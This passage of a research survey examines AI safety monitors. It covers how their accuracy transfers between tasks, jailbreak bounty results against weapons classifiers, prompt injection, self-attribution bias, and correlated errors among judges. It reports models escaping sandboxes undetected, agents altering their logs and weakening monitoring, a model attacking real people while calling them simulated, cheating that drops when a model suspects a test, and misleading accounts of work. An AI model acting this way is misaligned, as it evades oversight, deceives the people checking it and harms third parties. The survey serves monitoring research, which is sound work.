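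The same study shows that a monitor's score on one benchmark can be a poor predictor of its score on another. DeAction's developers reported that their monitor was 84% accurate on their own benchmark, but it was 58% accurate on OSGuard's actions with the same underlying model. It recognised 21% of the unsafe actions, while the same model with a simpler prompt recognised 48%.

Monitors can do better when they are tested on the kind of work they learned from. *AgentGuard* (2026) learned 15 guardrails from the past failures of coding agents and added them to a coding agent. Reviewers of the agent's runs counted 129 cases in which the guardrails prevented an abnormal action and 32 in which they did harm, mostly by stopping legitimate work. This result is far more encouraging than OSGuard's, but it doesn't show that the guardrails would help an agent that does a different kind of work, such as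 managing bank accounts.

A monitor's errors can be concentrated in one type of task, even within one benchmark. Gao found that a monitor that read the visible text had an overall false-positive rate of 2.7% on simulated agent tasks, but both of its false alarms came from the Slack tasks, where the rate was 14%.

### When new skills change the agent

An agent's behavior can also change without a new model. Developers often give agents "skills", reusable written instructions for tasks such as uploading files or completing a purchase. In November 2026, *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* reported that harmless skills made five models more likely to act on harmful requests, raising the share of these requests that led to at least one unsafe action by an average of 10.3 percentage points. In one example, an agent that had refused to microwave a phone did so after receiving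 general instructions for household tasks.

The researchers tested whether a language model that checks each action would still work after this change. For one acting model, Qwen3-30B, the figures below show the percentage of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action.

| Type of task | No skills, no monitor | No skills, with monitor | Skills, no monitor | Skills, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
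| Simulated household | 71.3 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 44.0 |
| Online tools | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.7 | 6.9 |
| Computer use | 53.8 | 16.9 | 66.2 | 20.0 |

The monitor prevented a larger share of unsafe runs when the agent had skills than when it didn't. The share rose from 46% to 49% in the household tasks, from 70% to 78% in the online tasks and from 69% to 70% in the computer tasks. The skills made the agent propose more unsafe actions, but they don't seem to have made those actions harder to recognise.

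The type of task mattered much more than the skills did. In the household tasks, the monitor still let through an unsafe action in 44% of cases. Its success on the other tasks doesn't contradict the OSGuard results, because the users in this test asked for something harmful, which a monitor can often detect from the request. The requests in OSGuard were innocent, as they are with most overeager actions.

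### A test that would settle the matter

None of these studies tests a trained monitor on live actions where both the type of work and the acting model are new to it. Google DeepMind and Fomin tested unfamiliar inputs but not actions, while OSGuard tested live actions but only with prompted monitors. A decisive test would train a probe and a text classifier on some kinds of work, such as programming and web browsing, and then run them on others, such as accounting. It would also use acting models that contributed nothing to the text classifier's training. The probe's developers could adapt it to each new model, but only with unlabelled activations.

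The unsafe actions would have to come from the agents' own attempts at realistic tasks, since invented ones can be too easy to recognise. A large prompted model would judge the same actions with the same information. The researchers would fix every threshold in advance and report false alarms per task, so that a monitor couldn't gain an advantage by blocking more actions.

Such a test would need to be much larger than OSGuard's. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 200 harmful actions per monitor to distinguish one that misses 10% of them from one that misses 20%, and that many for each kind of work if they wanted separate results. If the small monitors' miss rates stayed close to the large model's, there would be little reason to pay for the large model on every action. If the small monitors' miss rates rose sharply, a cascade would have to send unfamiliar work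 to the large model even when the probe gave it a low score, which would require a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar work.

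## How far monitors can be evaded

An unfamiliar input can mislead a monitor by accident, but an attacker searches for inputs that mislead it and may need only one. The attacker may be a user who wants help the model isn't supposed to give, or a stranger whose prompt injection has redirected an agent working for an innocent user. Even without an attacker, a monitor can miss harmful actions if the acting model behaves differently when it has reason to think it is being monitored.

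Whether a monitor fails on the same attacks as the acting model can matter as much as the monitor's error rate. Suppose 10% of attacks work on the acting model and 10% would get past the monitor. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the same attacks work on both, 10% succeed and the monitor adds no protection.

### Attacks by users

In self-monitoring, the same weights read the same prompt for both the action and the check, so when the user is the attacker, wording that leads the model to accept a harmful request will probably affect its check as well. A second language model or a trained classifier may also read the user's words, but it usually has different weights, so the attacker has to find wording that works on both it and the acting model. Auto mode's reviewer is an exception, because it relies on the user's messages to decide what is allowed.

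A probe has its own weights, but its input comes from the model under attack. Anthropic still argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can influence a model's final output much more easily than its internal activations. No wording can get an agent past a fixed limit, such as a credential that lacks a permission. But a fixed limit can't detect whether an answer explains how to make a weapon.

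Anthropic has published results of attacks on its classifiers for weapons information. The first version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The company then offered rewards to anyone who could break it, and one participant or team found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject.

Cunningham and colleagues used a similar reward programme to compare the four later systems whose costs they reported. Participants had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of points, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many points as an unguarded model's answer. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five questions.

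| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Four of the 13 strategies that worked against the separate classifiers got harmful answers to all eight questions. Those four took an average of 27 hours to find. Against the exchange classifier, one strategy got harmful answers to all eight questions, after 100 hours, and none did so against the cascade or the production system.

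### How certain the ranking is

The counts in the table are too small to establish the steady improvement that its order suggests. The last column is calculated from the counts, assuming that discoveries are independent and occur at a constant rate. If λ is the expected number of discoveries in 198,000 attempts, the chance of at most one is e^(−λ)(1 + λ), which falls to 2.5% when λ is 5.57. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), which falls to 2.5% when λ is 0.025. Dividing both values of λ by 198 gives a range of roughly 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the oldest system's measured rate of 0.019.

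If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the newest would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence for the redesign as a whole is a little stronger. The three later systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and if all four systems were equally vulnerable, a difference this large in their favour would occur about 4.5% of the time. Both percentages probably overstate the evidence, because one participant may send thousands of variations on the same idea, so the attempts aren't independent.

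Collecting enough data to tell whether the cascade or the production system has the higher rate would be very expensive. If the true rates were exactly those measured, researchers would need nearly eight million attempts on each system to detect the difference reliably by the usual standards, about 40 times as many as they made on the production system.

The systems also guarded different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the oldest system, Claude Opus 4 for the next two, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the production system. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change of model affects the first comparison much, because earlier work found that a system's resistance depends mainly on its classifiers. But they also changed the questions and the reward structure before testing the cascade. Participants took an average of 33 hours to find each vulnerability in the cascade, less than for the exchange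 classifier, although they found vulnerabilities in the two systems at almost the same rate per attempt.

The time to a first success may matter more to an attacker than the success rate, since anyone who finds a working strategy can reuse or share it. Participants spent about 1,736 hours in total on the production system, and the only high-risk vulnerability found in it took 30 hours to find. Most participants evidently found nothing, but a determined attacker could readily spend 30 hours.

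Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, which no participant had managed in 569,000 attempts. This suggests that when participants in a reward programme find no universal jailbreak, that is only weak evidence about what the most skilled attackers can do. The cascade is not necessarily easy to defeat, since Cunningham and colleagues report that the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. They report no similar outside success against the production system.

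Some attacks also make the guarded model less useful to the attacker. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with and without two attacks like those that had worked against the oldest system. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. Someone who used the second attack to get past the classifiers might receive wrong instructions without being able to tell. But because the two attacks reduced accuracy by such different amounts, the researchers worry that attackers could find others that reduce it less.

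### Known jailbreaks and new ones

Anthropic's results for its production system don't show whether probes really are harder to fool, because that system combines a probe with a text classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested probes and prompted models separately on requests for help with cyberattacks. For one test, the researchers altered the requests with publicly known jailbreaks. For another, which they call adaptive, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each request to make it harder to recognise. The results, in per cent, were:

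| Monitor | Plain requests missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Adaptive prompts missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58 | 2.41 | 42.46 | 6.71 |
| Selected probe, scores combined differently | 8.12 | 3.58 | 22.97 | 12.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58 | 8.74 | 20.65 | 14.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01 | 10.64 | 33.87 | 6.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 11.37 | 10.64 | 41.76 | 25.50 |

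The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of plain requests. The probe did much better than Flash on known jailbreaks. Although it hadn't trained on any of these jailbreaks, it missed a smaller share of them than of the plain requests, probably because the alterations made the requests stand out. But the probe missed about twice as many adaptive prompts as Flash. The percentages are consistent with a set of 431 adaptive prompts, which would mean 183 misses for the probe and 89 for Flash, a gap far too large to be chance.

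These results are evidence against the claim that probes are generally harder to fool, but they don't show that activations are a poor source of evidence. A version of the same probe that combined its scores differently missed 22.97% of the adaptive prompts, nearly as few as Flash. Flash and this version did better than the selected probe partly because they were stricter, and each flagged about twice as many harmless security questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the same number of these questions as the selected probe, and its lead over that probe on the adaptive prompts was much smaller than Flash's. One very strict probe missed only 3.94% of the adaptive prompts, but it flagged 44% of harmless long inputs.

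A developer who tested only on known jailbreaks would have chosen the selected probe over Flash and had no warning of its weakness. Even the adaptive test was probably too easy, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each prompt in a single attempt, with no information about how a monitor had scored it. The researchers had first tried giving the writing model feedback and letting it try again, which did not work significantly better, but a person with time and a working account might do better. The replay test of the Iris Cyber Probe had a similar limitation.

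The researchers conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite other work arguing that this may be impossible. They present their monitors as a supplement to measures that deal with whole user accounts. That makes sense for a service where finding a jailbreak takes thousands of attempts, because the failed attempts give the developer many chances to notice the attacker. The developer has far fewer chances to notice an attacker who already has a working strategy.

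All of these tests concern text. The Gemini monitors screened only prompts, and Anthropic's participants sought written answers. Someone who wants an agent to delete files must also get a tool call past any monitor that checks actions, and a deletion is harder to disguise than a request.

### Hidden instructions

How well a monitor resists a prompt injection depends mainly on whether the planted text reaches the monitor as well as the agent. The text reaches self-monitoring and probes through the acting model, and it can reach OpenAI's reviewer through tool results. It doesn't directly reach Anthropic's and Google's reviewers, and fixed limits don't depend on any text.

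A reviewer that never sees the injected text can still misjudge the resulting action. An action close to what the user requested can look legitimate, as many did in OSGuard's tests with hidden hazards.

Auto mode's perfect result in the Trajectory Labs tests is weak evidence of how well its reviewer works, because almost no injections would have succeeded against Anthropic's models even without it. The tests are more informative about Codex, where Auto-review stopped roughly seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic's reviewer still missed some of Apollo Research's synthetic attacks after Anthropic had improved it.

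Training the acting model to resist injections and hiding injections from the reviewer are useful together because the two defenses fail for different reasons. To get past both, an injection has to redirect the agent, and the resulting action has to look acceptable to a reviewer that never saw the injection. This reasoning is sound, but testing it would require acting models that follow injections often enough for researchers to measure how many of the resulting actions the reviewer blocks.

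### Models that respond to monitoring

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models before their release, calls a system "monitorable" to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the institute's technical account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

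Some monitors read a model's written reasoning, which can reveal a bad plan before the model acts on it. These monitors have less to read if the model can reason without writing its thoughts down. AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes.

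Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told.

When OpenAI told agents in its own tests that a monitor was present, they wrote noticeably less reasoning. Announcing a monitor can therefore remove some of the evidence it relies on, though this result doesn't show that the agents behaved any worse.

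In another AISI experiment, researchers had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for each earlier model. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%.

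An attempt counted towards the 45% only if the model both left the sandbox and went undetected, so the figure is not the monitor's false-negative rate. A model that was better at escaping would raise it even if the monitor caught the same share of attempts. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and excluded the 64% of episodes in which the model refused. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all episodes there ended in an undetected escape. The researchers set the task, so the result measures the model's ability to escape undetected rather than its inclination to try.

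The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. Google DeepMind likewise acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, so it still contained evidence that a monitor could find.

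### When a model recognises a test

Developers use tests to estimate a monitor's error rates and how often a model misbehaves. Both estimates may be wrong if the model acts differently in tests than in real use. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网. Gemini 4 Argon wrote outright that the evaluator was reading its reasoning.

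A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic tried to measure the effect in transcripts from an automated audit. An investigator with access to readings of the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored from 1 to 10 how far it showed the model treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that treating it as a test had shaped a definite choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema finds Anthropic's wording unclear and objects that the company barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

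A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is in a benchmark can greatly change how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered an easy way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, this comparison used one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

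If the result holds more widely, a developer who measured cheating in an obvious test would underestimate it by a factor of about five. The harmful actions that still occurred in the test might also be unrepresentative, so a monitor tuned on them could miss others in ordinary use. But the model cheated less when told about the test, so telling a model that it is monitored might prevent some harmful actions without blocking anything. That benefit would disappear whenever the model's input suggested that nobody was checking.

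peralice also came across a problem for any monitor that reads an agent's account of its work. At first, Fable 5.2 appeared almost never to cheat across a larger benchmark, and its explanations made the automated grader's accusations look like bugs. On closer inspection, the model had described numbers that differed from those in its code, and the difference mattered. A reviewer that receives only the user's words and the agent's commands would not have had that explanation in front of it.

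An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows that an explanation can mislead even when it appears in the model's private reasoning. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A monitor that accepted this reasoning would have let the attack continue.

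In the same simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The model apparently had the information needed for a veto but didn't use it when it acted. This gives some support for asking the model a separate question about each action. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

### Designs that depend on the acting model's cooperation

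Self-monitoring is the most vulnerable when the acting model changes its behavior in response to monitoring, because the tendencies that lead a model to take a harmful action can also affect its judgment of that action. A second model with a separate context avoids part of this problem, unless it has the same weights or relies on reasoning that the acting model may no longer write. Auto mode and Auto-review don't show their reviewers the agent's private reasoning, so shorter reasoning wouldn't affect them directly. They would still have the same difficulty as AISI's action-only monitor, which had to judge a command's purpose from the command itself.

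Probes may have an advantage here because a model that solves a problem without writing anything still computes activations, which probes can read. Anthropic's audit used internal readings to look for signs that the model was responding to being tested, even if it didn't say so. But AISI's reported results don't include a test of probes, and a probe trained to detect one kind of harm may miss a different kind that the model never mentions. If developers use the verdicts of any type of monitor in training, the model can learn only to satisfy that monitor.

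Fixed limits don't depend on the model's cooperation, but engineers have to build them correctly. AISI's sandboxes were fixed limits, and some models escaped the weakest one. The OpenAI model that got past its network restrictions in September did so in real use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argued that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The report listed limitations of this argument, including that models may recognise evaluations more often, and be more capable of acting covertly, than the company believes.

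METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

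Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Their agreement depends mostly on the models' limited capabilities, so it may not apply to stronger models. Mythos 5.2, which did much better than its predecessors against AISI's action monitor, came out after the review.

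## Whether judging one's own action differs from judging another's

A model that isn't trying to evade a monitor may still judge its own actions too favourably. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate how risky or correct actions were, varying where in the conversation each action appeared. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output than when the same action was presented in a new conversation. This matters most for self-monitoring, where the acting model always judges its action inside the conversation that produced it.

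### The same action in two contexts

In the baseline condition, Khullar and colleagues put the action in the user's turn of a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. They compared this with two follow-up formats. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response. In the previous-turn format, the action was in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asked for a rating.

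One test used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. The models wrote patches, which are changes to the code, and the benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. In a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means a failing patch outscored a working one in about 1% of pairs in a new conversation and about 11% in the same-turn format.

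The AUROC fell because the bias mainly raised the ratings of failing patches, so more of them ranked above passing ones. Moving the threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change the ranking.

In another test, the code given to the models contained hidden comments with instructions to write insecure patches. The researchers kept only the insecure patches, so a good monitor would have rejected them all. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely. A fivefold rise could be from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, so the ratio alone doesn't show how many insecure patches would be approved.

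The most extreme changes came in a simulated office, where an agent could read and send email and leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Opposite reversals were five to ten times rarer, so random variation probably doesn't explain the changes. Changes this large were infrequent, but any one of them would let a leak past a monitor with veto power, since no sensible threshold blocks an action with a risk score of 0. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a smaller average effect in a simpler case. After researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

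### Ruling out simpler explanations

The bias doesn't seem to depend on the model being told that the action is its own. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in new conversations and told each model that it had written them, that another model had written them, or nothing about who wrote them. A given model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale across these conditions. Telling a self-monitor to treat its action as someone else's work may therefore do little good, although the researchers varied the stated author only in new conversations.

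The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security of code, but this had no consistent effect on the bias either.

To test whether the follow-up formats raise ratings regardless of who wrote the action, the researchers placed one model's patches in another model's earlier turn, as if the second model had written them. The bias was then much weaker and often absent. The models must therefore be responding to something about text they generated themselves, though the researchers don't know what.

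This last result also means that the usual tests of a monitor can miss the problem. Developers often test monitors off-policy, on a fixed collection of actions by people or other models. In off-policy tests on code, the AUROC in both follow-up formats was 0.99, the same as in a new conversation. It dropped to 0.89 and 0.92 only in on-policy tests, where the model judged patches it had written. Suppose a developer blocks patches rated below 6 because failing patches in the test collection usually score about 4. If the model gives its own failing patches a 7, the monitor will approve them in use.

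The pattern has exceptions. Ratings also shifted in 200 prewritten scenarios of computer use, such as phishing emails and fake technical support, although none of the models had generated those actions. With prewritten essays on ethical questions, seven of the ten models became harsher, and the average shift ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B. A developer therefore has to measure the bias for each model and task rather than apply a fixed correction.

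The experiments were also short and simple. They didn't cover agents that work for many turns or long conversations that the harness has condensed. They included few cases in which a model did something extremely harmful of its own accord. The newest models tested were from the GPT-5 generation, so the size of the bias in current agents is uncertain.

The harness can remedy this kind of bias by copying the transcript and the proposed action into a new conversation and requesting the verdict there. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, because the server can't reuse the work it has already done for the agent. The reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Chrome already work in separate contexts. Confessions, the self-reports that OpenAI trains models to give, are more exposed to the bias. In the discussion of the study's online summary, *self attribution bias when ai monitors go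 easy on themselves*, a commenter who works on confessions noted that they use the previous-turn format.

### Self-preference and the self-correction blind spot

Researchers have reported two other ways in which models treat their own output differently, and each needs a different remedy. Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own output over someone else's. The two texts differ, so the model may favour its own for a good reason or because of the style. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same text differently depending on where it appears.

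Much of the early evidence for self-preference may have come from judges that were guessing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that got a question wrong will probably also struggle to tell which of two answers is right, so it may pick its own wrong answer without favoring it for being its own. They tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measuring how often the judge picked the replacement.

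Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, and other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more. Even after accounting for this uncertainty, Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points on a test of general helpfulness.

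Style seems to explain at least some of the remainder. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked five models whether a given program was their own work. The models' balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a clear self-preference, which disappeared after the researchers removed comments and other surface features from the code. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that when models can tell their own transcripts from inserted ones, they rely partly on superficial cues, and that they rarely do it without being asked. A copy of the acting model that reviews code in a new conversation will therefore usually have little idea that the acting model wrote it.

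The self-correction blind spot is a failure to fix an error in one's own answer that one would fix in somebody else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and let the model continue. The mistakes ranged from "the answer to 1 + 1 is 3" to faulty steps in long calculations. Tsui defined the blind spot as

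1 − *P*(correct | error in the model's answer) / *P*(correct | same error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when the mistake is its own rather than the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the mistake and 28% of the time when the mistake is in its own answer, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

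That figure comes from planted errors, many of them obvious. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, a small but useful share. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

Training appears to cause much of the blind spot. Ordinary training conversations rarely show anyone correcting a mistake, and further training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Self-attribution bias looks harder to remove within the conversation, since extra reasoning had no consistent effect on it.

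### What a copy gets wrong in a fresh context

A copy of a model shows little favouritism towards that model's actions when it judges them in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that, in the baseline format, models were only minimally more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches.

A copy of a model can even be too harsh when it reviews that model's work. In a pilot reported in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A separate call to the same model and gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer, then each reviewed every solution.

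| Reviewer | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 15% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44% | 2% |

Used as a veto, the copy would have caught many more errors but blocked about a third of the good work. The comparison doesn't show that the copy was harsh because the work was its own, since neither reviewer judged solutions by any other model. Some of the gap also arose because Tanveer counted the 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews that were unreadable as approvals. Still, the result is evidence against assuming a copy will always be lenient.

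Starting a new session doesn't add to what a model knows. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% and single reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. The study was small, and Song excluded one run because its records couldn't be verified. The model missed more than 70% of the planted errors in every condition, so its ability to notice errors mattered far more than the choice of session.

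### Errors that different models share

A different model may catch harmful actions that a copy of the acting model would miss, but how much it helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. If either of two monitors can veto an action, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for how often two monitors fail together. If the monitors' miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

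*P*(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When both rates are 10%, this equals 1% + 9% × ρ. The two middle rows of the table use average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, the first between models from different families and the second between models from the same family.

| Correlation of errors | Both monitors miss | Second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
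| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 42% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

Even a moderate correlation between the two monitors removes much of the expected benefit of using both. At a correlation of 0.36, the pair lets through more than four times as many harmful actions as it would if the monitors were independent, but fewer than half as many as one monitor alone.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether simple claims were true, read the verdicts with probes, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. Pairs from the same family did so for 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families for 8.9%. With another type of probe, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so pairing models from different families didn't reliably reduce shared errors.

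A second monitor's accuracy matters as well as its independence from the first. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of the actions it should block. If the second is from the same model family, also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.36 with the first monitor's, the pair misses 4.2%. If the second is from another family, misses 15%, and the correlation is 0.26, the pair misses 4.3%. The more independent monitor gives no advantage here because it misses more actions.

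Reading activations didn't make the models' errors more independent either. Two probes both accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for two text answers, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were slightly more correlated than those of the text answers. A different combination, a probe paired with a text classifier, worked well in Anthropic's tests.

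The overlap may be growing as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. It builds on a simpler formula:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here two models "agree" on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly.

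They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in a larger collection. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Mistakes in the official answers could explain part of this, since accurate models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. But the agreement was well above chance for nearly every pair of models, including weak ones.

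Shared mistakes also lead judges to rate answers too highly. In Goel and colleagues' tests, judges without access to the correct answers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

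*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a similar overlap between safety monitors and the models they protect, so the monitors add less protection.

### Adding more judges

A developer might hope to overcome shared errors with a larger panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this to an equivalent number of independent judges:

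*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges can't raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new ones are less correlated with the rest.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time by majority vote, and its best member alone was right 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even a rule that let any single judge object would have missed those 51.

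Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The people also disagreed on some questions, so a model's "error" may sometimes have been a reasonable reading. But the correlation was similar on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

Majority voting can also discard correct answers that only some models give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Letting any one monitor veto an action would make use of such minority answers, but any monitor's false alarm would then block an action too.

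*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains why shared errors are also hard to notice. Averaging the judges' scores cancels mistakes that only some of them make, but a mistake they all make changes the average without causing disagreement.

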